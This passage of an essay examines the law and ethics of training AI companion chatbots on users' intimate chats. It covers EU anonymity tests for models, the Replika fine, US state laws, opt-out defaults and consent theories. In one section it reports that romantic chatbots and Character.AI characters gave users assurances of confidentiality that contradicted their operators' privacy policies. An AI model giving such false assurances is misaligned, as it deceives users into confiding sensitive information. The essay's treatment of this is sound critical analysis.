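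The Council's position on training may matter more to companion users than the definition does. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, on the basis of legitimate interest, and that people would have a right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make such training lawful almost automatically, and that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing. White reports that the Council would also allow the use of sensitive data in training, with new safeguards. The Commission's version of that exception was meant for sensitive data that remained in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. An operator that trains a companion on conversations about grief and sex could hardly claim that sensitive data remained despite such efforts.

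None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides have to negotiate. Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, reports that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting Parliament's position, said in July that the definition of personal data should stay as it is.

### When a model counts as anonymous

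Somebody may be able to recover what the nurse wrote from a model's weights, even though the weights contain no entry for her. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) therefore concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that its answers would reveal such data, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain them.

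This must hold "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. Noor and colleagues found that repetition makes a detail much easier to extract. An operator's average could be low because most users tell their stories once, while the nurse, who keeps returning to her husband's funeral, remains exposed.

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and ordinary testing can't rule out a small risk. Suppose an operator plants 1,000 invented secrets in its training data and extracts none. If p is the true chance of extracting each one, and the results are independent, the chance of finding none is:

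(1 − p)^1,000

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The test is therefore consistent with a leak rate as high as three in 1,000, or 3,000 people on a service with a million users. The estimate would also be too low if the planted secrets appeared less often than real users' stories.

The EDPB tells regulators to look at several kinds of evidence:

- **Choice and preparation of data.** The operator should be able to show how it selected its sources, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and what it filtered out.
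- **Training method.** Regulators should check for steps that reduce memorisation, and above all for techniques such as differential privacy.
- **Attack tests.** These include membership inference, attempts to make the model repeat its training text, and attempts to reconstruct the data. The records should show who ran each test, when and how.
- **Documents.** The operator should have an analysis of likely attackers, any reports of code reviews, and the ratio of training data to the number of parameters in the model.

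No item on this list is decisive. Tests provide evidence only about the attacks they cover, and Borkar and colleagues' results suggest that an operator would have to repeat them for each new version of a model. Filters on a chatbot's output may stop it from repeating the nurse's words to other users, but somebody who has the weights can bypass them. Regulators may therefore demand more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. If an operator can't demonstrate that its model is anonymous, a regulator can treat that as a breach of the GDPR's duty to show compliance.

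Whether a model contains personal data also matters to whoever acquires it. If it does, the EDPB expects the new owner to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its use, even if the training broke the law. An article on Mondaq points out that the EDPB's opinion doesn't cover the special rules for sensitive data. That is a serious gap for models trained on companion chats.

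### The fine against Replika's developer

The best-known European decision about a companion chatbot didn't depend on whether users could be identified, because the operator had their accounts. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's operator, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy because it was concerned about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

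The Garante found that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for the different ways it used people's data, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka said that minors could not use Replika, but had no way to check anyone's age at registration or later. It had since added age checks, but the Garante still found them deficient. Luka had the right to challenge the decision in an Italian court.

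The fine left open whether Luka could lawfully train models on users' chats. When the Garante announced it in May 2025, it also opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained the model behind Replika, what data it had used and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised that data. The EDPB's test depends on these facts.

### The United States

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only to certain organisations, including health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle patients' data for them. It protects the nurse's diagnosis in her neurologist's notes, but usually not when she types it into a companion app. If a hospital provided the chatbot to its patients, HIPAA would probably apply.

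The FTC can act against companion operators under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, which it used against BetterHelp. It can easily challenge an operator that promises confidentiality and then shares chats with advertisers. In 2024, the agency's staff warned that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training could also be unfair or deceptive. The FTC has a harder case against an operator that openly states that it trains on intimate chats, because the agency would have to show that the practice causes substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. The FTC has stronger powers over data from children under 13.

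In a 2012 report, the FTC set out when it would treat data as no longer linked to a person. A company must take reasonable steps to de-identify the data, promise publicly not to re-identify them, and bind anyone who receives them to the same promise. Several states have put similar conditions into law. Unlike the EU test, this one gives considerable weight to promises.

| State law | What it covers | Limits on the use of chats | Main gaps |
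|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 452 (2025) | Mental health chatbots | Bans most sale and sharing of what users type, and its use to target advertisements | Companions not presented as therapy; the operator's own training |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger businesses | Lets people delete data, stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive data | Small operators; de-identified chats; users have to opt out |
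| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Almost none; it concerns disclosure, suicide prevention and minors | Training and retention |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Health data outside HIPAA, including inferences | Requires consent for uses beyond the service requested, and signed authorisation for a sale | De-identified chats; chats that reveal nothing about health |

Utah's ban covers anything a user types, whether or not it identifies her, so a seller can't avoid the ban by removing names, and courts don't have to decide how easily someone could identify her. But the law applies only to chatbots that their suppliers present as offering therapy or help with mental health, or that a reasonable person would believe offer it. A chatbot marketed as a girlfriend may fall outside the law, even if its users talk mostly about depression.

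California has gone further than other states on models. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. A model that can repeat the nurse's messages could therefore contain personal information under California law, much as it could under the EDPB's opinion.

Like SB 243, New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, and Washington's, passed in 2026, deal mainly with safety and disclosure. A state's general privacy law is therefore more likely than its chatbot law to restrict a company that trains on adults' companion chats.

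### Whether cheap re-identification changes the test

Recital 26 refers to cost, time and technological developments, and AI agents have changed all three. Even if an agent correctly named the author of only one companion log in 100, each correct name would cost $100 to $400 at Lermen and colleagues' prices, plus the cost of checking the matches. It's hard to call that a disproportionate effort for an insurer, a blackmailer or an angry former husband. A company that keeps "anonymous" chats for five years also has to consider what agents will be able to do by the end of that period.

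There are good arguments on the other side. The legal test is what somebody is reasonably likely to do, not what a researcher has shown to be possible. A labelling contractor whose staff work without web access, and who would lose the contract for looking anyone up, is unlikely to run such a search. The highest success rates are for people with public careers, and most of the names produced in a realistic version of Pham and colleagues' test would be wrong. If almost any personal story counted as personal data for everyone who held it, companies would also have less reason to pseudonymise it. Some duties also make no sense for a company that can't identify anyone. The Court noted in *EDPS v SRB*, for example, that such a company can't be required to inform the people concerned.

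The argument from low success rates is the weakest of these, because an attacker can pick out the most revealing logs first. Wrong names don't remove the problem either, because information extracted from a model can be personal data even if it is inaccurate, as the EDPB notes.

The argument from the contractor's circumstances is stronger, but it applies only to data that stay in those circumstances. Single messages on a locked-down computer may well be anonymous for the person labelling them. A complete companion history probably isn't anonymous for anyone who can search the web, and publishing it would make it available to all of them. An operator that disagrees could test this before sharing the logs by having an agent try to identify a sample of consenting users, and repeat the test when better models appear.

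## Consent, and what developers owe the people whose chats they use

Developers have considerable legal freedom over whether to ask people before training on their chats. Most of the largest US developers don't ask, and they train on consumer chats unless the user finds and changes the right setting.

### Training by default

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thin because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice on the page where people chat with Amazon's Nova models.

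Microsoft has since stopped. The table updates King and colleagues' findings using OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), Google's privacy notice for Gemini, Microsoft's page on its new Copilot app, ConductAtlas's record of Anthropic's July 2026 policy, and Briceño's (2025) fact-check of Meta. The entries for Amazon and Meta date from 2025.

| Chatbot | Trains on typed chats by default? | How users can refuse | What the company may still use |
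|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | Apparently | No method given | Not stated |
| ChatGPT | Yes | A setting, or temporary chats | Possibly chats from before the user refused |
| Claude | Yes | A setting | Chats flagged for safety, and feedback |
| Copilot | No, in the app released in August 2026 | No need to | Feedback, but not to train foundation models |
| Gemini | Yes | A setting, or temporary chats | Feedback with up to 24 hours of chats, and anonymised data |
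| Meta AI | Yes | No method in the US | Not applicable |

How much Gemini's exception for anonymised data matters depends on how thoroughly Google anonymises the chats.

Some of these companies already ask for consent in certain cases. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' chats unless they opt in. Google doesn't train on voice recordings unless the user agrees, so it would need the nurse's permission to train on a recording of her saying "it's MS", but not to train on the same words if she typed them. King and colleagues report that in 2025 Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they had opted in.

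### How companies present the choice

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had switched training on. It announced a change to this policy in August 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. To keep using Claude, existing users had to choose in a pop-up window by 8 October whether to allow training. The window had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below, a training switch that Anthropic had already set to "On", according to The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*.

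Anthropic presented its new policy on training with users' chats as giving them a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is more accurate, because a user who clicked "Accept" on the pop-up without reading further had agreed to training. But every user saw the question in the pop-up, and many would have missed a setting several menus deep. Anthropic could have used the same pop-up and left the training switch unset until the user chose. Agreeing also extended the time Anthropic kept new chats from 30 days to five years.

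OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues argue that this wording makes people feel guilty about refusing. The label is true, but it doesn't mention that a reviewer may read the chats or that a model may memorise them.

Users who refuse can also lose their chat history. A TechRadar journalist wanted to stop Google's staff from reviewing his chats, but found that Gemini would then drop any conversation he left for 72 hours. In *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, he wrote that he left the setting on, and noted that ChatGPT let people refuse training and keep their history. According to McNeal, Google is now introducing a separate training setting that will let people do the same. The loss would be much worse on a companion app, where it could include the companion's memory of the relationship.

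Defaults can greatly change how many people agree to something. In an experiment published in 2002, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with nearly everyone when they had to tick a box to say no. The effect on consent to training could be larger or smaller, because the wording of the question also differed between the two versions, and a few emails matter less than a year of private conversations. Developers could settle this by publishing how many of their users change the training setting.

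### What users understand

Few people read privacy policies. King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading every policy a person encounters would take hundreds of hours, and they had to consult six OpenAI documents to work out what the company did with chats. In surveys that Joseph Turow and colleagues ran between 2003 and 2015, a majority of Americans wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission.

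There is less evidence about chatbots in particular. For *It's a Fair Game* (2024), Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users of chatbots based on language models and found that mistaken ideas about how the systems worked limited their understanding of the risks. Even careful readers may not find the facts they need. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed romantic chatbots and found only one that it could confirm met its minimum security standards. It couldn't tell whether most of the others did. In *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King told ABC News that outsiders still don't know what data companies remove from chats before training.

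Companion users who pay attention to privacy have specific worries. In the Reddit posts that Azam and colleagues collected, one user cancelled a paid subscription and deleted the account because they believed a new policy would allow training on role-play. They considered the role-play a personal story and wanted a choice about its use. Another couldn't tell from a shield symbol in the app whether outside companies might train on the chats. A third asked which staff could read conversations, and what would happen if a user later took a job at the company. Azam and colleagues found these posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "policy", so the posts can't be used to estimate how many users are concerned.

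### When the chatbot promises confidentiality

A user who doesn't read the policy may ask the chatbot instead. Azam and colleagues cite Ragab and colleagues, who found that romantic chatbots gave assurances that contradicted their operators' privacy policies. Characters on Character.AI gave similar assurances.

A false answer of this kind undermines consent more than a vague policy does, because the user has asked a direct question and acts on the reply. She usually asks because she is about to confide something, and a correct statement elsewhere on the website doesn't help her.

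An operator can easily check whether its characters misstate its privacy policy by asking each one whether the chat is private and comparing the answers with the policy. It can then have software recognise such questions and reply with a fixed, accurate text. Role-play makes this harder, because a therapist in a story may promise confidentiality as part of the plot. But the operator can't know whether the user is asking seriously, and stepping out of the story for one message is only a small interruption.

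### Five positions

#### Notice and an opt-out

Defenders of the current practice can point out that the risk to most people is small, because a model rarely repeats a message it was trained on only once. Everyone who uses a chatbot benefits when it improves, but one person's refusal makes almost no difference to the model. If developers relied on volunteers, many people who wanted a better companion would therefore let others contribute. People who see too many consent screens also learn to click through them.

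This argument works only if people who would object know they can. It also relies on the average risk, which is misleading for someone like the nurse, who tells the same distinctive story many times.

#### Asking first

King and colleagues want policymakers to require developers to get users' agreement before training on their chats. A company that has to ask must explain its plans well enough to persuade people, and the chats of anyone who misses the request stay out of the training data. Developers already leave out paying organisations' chats by default, even though these customers can afford lawyers to read the terms. Ordinary users have to find the opt-out themselves, and King and colleagues object to this difference.

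But an opt-in screen can mislead people as easily as an opt-out screen can. Asking for consent at sign-up is also a problem on a companion app. The nurse downloaded hers because she couldn't sleep, and she had no diagnosis to protect at the time, but a yes then would have covered everything she confided over the following months.

#### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a different approach, in which information carries the norms of the setting where it was shared. A patient tells a doctor about an illness to get treatment, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum judges a new use of information by comparing it with the established one, looking at whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A use that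 breaks the norms faces a presumption against it unless its defenders can show that it serves the purposes of the setting better.

The nurse tells a companion about her diagnosis to get comfort. If the operator trains a model on her message, annotators may see it, and conceivably so may strangers who use the model. She did not share it on those terms. The operator could reply that training makes companions better at comforting people, which is what companion chats are for. That is a reasonable defence of training that keeps her words from others, but a weak defence of letting contractors read her whole history.

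The main difficulty is that companion chatbots are too new to have settled norms. The posters in Azam and colleagues' study compared their chats to diaries, to conversations with friends at home and to stories they had written, and each comparison suggests different rules. Norms also shift with practice. If every company trains on chats for ten years, people may come to expect it, but that wouldn't make it fair.

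#### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to act in a client's interests because the client depends on them and can't easily check their work. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies are in a similar position because they invite trust and know far more about their users than users know about them. He proposed duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's, since people expect these companies to make money from data.

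The analogy fits a companion operator better than it fits a search engine or a social network, because the operator sells a confidant, and a user gets little from it unless she confides in it. An operator with a duty of loyalty couldn't use what the nurse said about her loneliness to sell her a more expensive subscription, even if she had clicked "Accept".

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Unlike doctors, who don't depend on exploiting patients' secrets for their living, some online companies earn most of their revenue from personal data. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as limits on their size or business models.

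Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while they pursue profits, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. This answers the legal point, but in practice a court would still have to decide what loyalty requires. The criticism about business models is weaker for a companion service funded by subscriptions than for one funded by advertising, although even a subscription service profits from keeping lonely people attached.

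#### No training on intimate chats

A stricter rule would bar operators from training on intimate chats even with users' consent. The best support for it is the technical evidence that nobody can tell a user how likely a future model is to repeat her words, or reliably remove them afterwards. Her consent is therefore poorly informed and hard to withdraw. Someone who depends on a companion may also find it hard to refuse its operator. One poster in Azam and colleagues' study described being "very addicted" to a platform while threatening to leave over an identity check.

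A ban would stop adults from contributing their chats even if they want to. It might also harm users, since a companion trained without real conversations about grief or suicide may respond badly when users bring up those subjects.

### Consent from before cheap re-identification

Suppose the nurse had used another companion chatbot in 2022 and agreed to let its operator train on her chats with her name removed. At the time, a reporter might have needed several days to identify her from the remaining text. By 2026, someone with the log could pay a few dollars to have an AI agent try.

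An operator that relies on notice would update its policy and leave a user to object, but she may have stopped using the app years ago and never see the update. If her agreement justifies the training, the operator should ask her again, because she agreed to a much smaller risk, and it should treat silence as a no. Nissenbaum's approach leads to a similar conclusion because, even if the recipients are the same as before, they can now find out whose illness they are reading about.

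Balkin's model is most useful here because it makes the company responsible for acting. A doctor who learns that a treatment is more dangerous than patients were told tells them without waiting to be asked. An operator with similar duties would follow the research on re-identification and delete or further redact its old logs when the risk rose, even if it couldn't reach the users.

None of the five positions offers a way to recall her words from a model that other people have already downloaded, though a ban would have avoided the problem. Publishing transcripts creates the same difficulty, and people can be exposed very soon after they consent. The scientists in Anthropic's interviews had agreed to have their transcripts published, and Li had traced some of them by the day after the release.

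### The sister who never agreed

The nurse can consent to the use of her own diagnosis, but not to the use of her sister's pregnancy. Both forms of consent therefore leave the sister out. She has no account settings to change, and she can't object to the use of a log that she doesn't know exists. Anthropic publishes a separate privacy policy for non-users, and Briceño reports that Meta may train on facts about people without accounts if they appear in other users' public posts. Rights for non-users help someone who finds her name in a chatbot's answer, but they seldom help someone whose secret is in a stored chat.

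Contextual integrity explains most clearly what goes wrong. People often discuss relatives with a friend or write about them in a diary, so the nurse probably did nothing unusual by mentioning the news. Sending it on to annotators is different, because the sister shared it within the family. A duty of loyalty fits less well, since a fiduciary owes it mainly to the client. But doctors keep what patients tell them about relatives confidential, and an operator could do the same.

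Requiring agreement from everyone mentioned would rule out most training on real conversations, because people rarely talk only about themselves. Even a ban on intimate chats would miss secrets about relatives that come up in other requests. A more workable rule is to remove or change facts about other people before training, particularly facts about health, sex and anything the user describes as a secret. A companion can learn to respond to family news without learning whose it was. Some facts will slip through, so limits on memorisation matter even more for the sister than for the nurse, who at least had a choice.

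### A fifteen-year-old user

Children can't legally consent to training, as King and colleagues point out, and nearly everyone accepts that developers shouldn't treat a child's failure to change a setting as agreement. King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, they inferred this from policies that didn't treat teenagers' chats separately, which is weaker evidence than an explicit statement. Microsoft said it excluded signed-in users under 18.

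A parent's permission works badly for companion chats. To decide sensibly, the parent would need to know what the child discusses, which may include the parent. A fiduciary would leave the chats out of the training data because it would put the child's interests first, and an operator under a ban would also leave them out.

A fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty is a harder problem. Anthropic accepts only adults and said in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that from July 2026 it might ask people to confirm their age or identity. But requiring every companion user to upload a passport would give the operator a much better way to identify them all. Several people whose posts Azam and colleagues studied objected to such checks because a stolen identity document is hard to replace.

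An operator can avoid this conflict when choosing training data by estimating age from the chats and leaving out every user who might be a minor, without asking anyone for documents. If the estimate is wrong about an adult, that adult can still use the app and the developer loses one person's data. A wrong estimate does much more harm when the operator uses it to decide who may log in.

### Would enough people agree?

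Developers may object that volunteers would provide too little data, or the wrong kind. Microsoft once made a version of this argument, writing in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that real consumers' chats offered "greater breadth and diversity in training data". However, it doesn't use them to train foundation models in its new Copilot app. Anthropic released several generations of Claude while training on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Its later change of policy suggests that it wanted more data than volunteers were providing, and it said the additional data would help with coding, reasoning and detecting harmful content.

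Research projects have collected many chats with permission. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and released a million of those conversations in 2024. About a fifth of the Character.AI users whom Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed donated their chat histories, though for research and not for commercial training. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. If only 1 per cent of them had agreed to training and each had sent 500 messages, the company would have had 60 million messages to train on.

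Asking for consent may leave a small operator with little data to train on. If it has 3,000 users and one in ten agrees, it has 300 people's chats. It may then train on them many times, which makes memorisation more likely, and it has too few people for differential privacy to hide each one among many others. Asking first would therefore protect those who refuse but could raise the risk for those who agree. The operator should tell volunteers about this risk, or start from a model that another company has trained and use the volunteers' chats only to test it.

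Volunteers may also differ from other users. WildChat's creators thought most of its users probably worked in or around IT, because of the website that hosted it. Researchers have studied this problem for longer in medicine. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records. People who consented differed from those who didn't, but not in a consistent direction, so a developer can't assume it knows how its own sample is biased.

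Suppose a companion chatbot has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them bereaved. If 5 per cent of the bereaved users and 20 per cent of the others agree to let their chats be used for training, the developer gets chats from 50 bereaved users and 1,800 others. The bereaved make up 10 per cent of users but 2.7 per cent of the people in the training data. The developer could restore the balance by counting each bereaved person's chats four times. But if it does so by repeating the text, the model becomes more likely to memorise those 50 people's accounts.

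Paying people chosen for a study avoids some of this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with language models. That many conversations is far too few to train a large model from scratch, but enough to show which groups a companion serves badly. However, people may hold back when they know researchers will read their chats, and such a project can't reproduce a year-long attachment.

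The objection is therefore strongest for small services and for rare, painful subjects. It doesn't justify taking everyone's chats by default, because developers can ask more users, pay for particular kinds of conversation, or learn from ratings and aggregate statistics.

### Duties with broad support

People who disagree about the five positions could still accept most of the following duties.

1. Developers should tell the truth about risk, in the policy and in the chat. An opt-out is useless to someone who doesn't know what she is refusing, so even defenders of the current practice need this. The statement should explain that a long log can identify its author without her name, that staff or contractors may read it, and that deleting a chat doesn't remove it from a finished model.

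2. They should ask separately about intimate chats and leave the answer blank until the user chooses. This follows from asking first and from contextual integrity, and Google's treatment of voice recordings shows that a company can apply different defaults to different material. Because classifiers miss sensitive passages, a companion operator should treat every chat as intimate.

3. They should ask again before a new use or a change of owner, and take silence as refusal. A person who trusted one company has not agreed to trust its buyer, and Balkin argues that a fiduciary's obligations should travel with the data. The Character.AI sale contract, which provides for moving chats without further consent, does the opposite.

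4. They should not penalise refusal. A user who says no should keep the same companion, memory and price. Microsoft's older Copilot app allowed people to refuse training while Microsoft continued to personalise their chats, so the two functions can be separated.

5. They should protect people who can't agree. That means leaving out users who may be minors and removing other people's secrets before training, since no user's consent covers either.

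6. They should go on protecting people after they agree. Consent to training isn't permission to be careless, so the operator should limit what the model can retain, test for leaks, and delete old logs when new attacks make them easier to trace.

Of these duties, defenders of notice and opt-out are most likely to resist the fourth, since a company might reasonably want to charge less to users who contribute their chats. Asking separately about intimate chats would also force most companion operators to change their defaults.

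### What remains disputed

The largest disagreement is whether an adult's separate, informed consent is enough to justify training on their intimate chats. A ban is hard to justify to a widow who understands the risk and wants other widows to have a better companion. It is easier to justify when the operator can't explain the risk or has done little to reduce it, because its users can't give informed consent. A regulator could make permission to train on these chats depend on the operator's tests for leakage, though it would have to decide how much leakage to tolerate.

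Safety exceptions are also contentious. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may still process chats flagged for safety review after a user opts out. On a companion app, many flagged chats would concern suicide or abuse. A developer may need such examples to build a filter that recognises a crisis, but people in crisis are among those least able to make a considered choice. One compromise would be to use these chats to train only the filter, never a model that writes replies. The filter could still reveal whose chats it was trained on, but it wouldn't repeat them to another user.

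People who favour asking users first disagree about whether to pay them. Paying recognises that chats have value, and it could bring in users who wouldn't volunteer. But a discount for users who agree means that those who refuse pay more, which would weigh most on users who are short of money. A one-off fee for a specific set of chats, which the user can read through first, puts less pressure on her than a lower monthly price in exchange for all her future chats.
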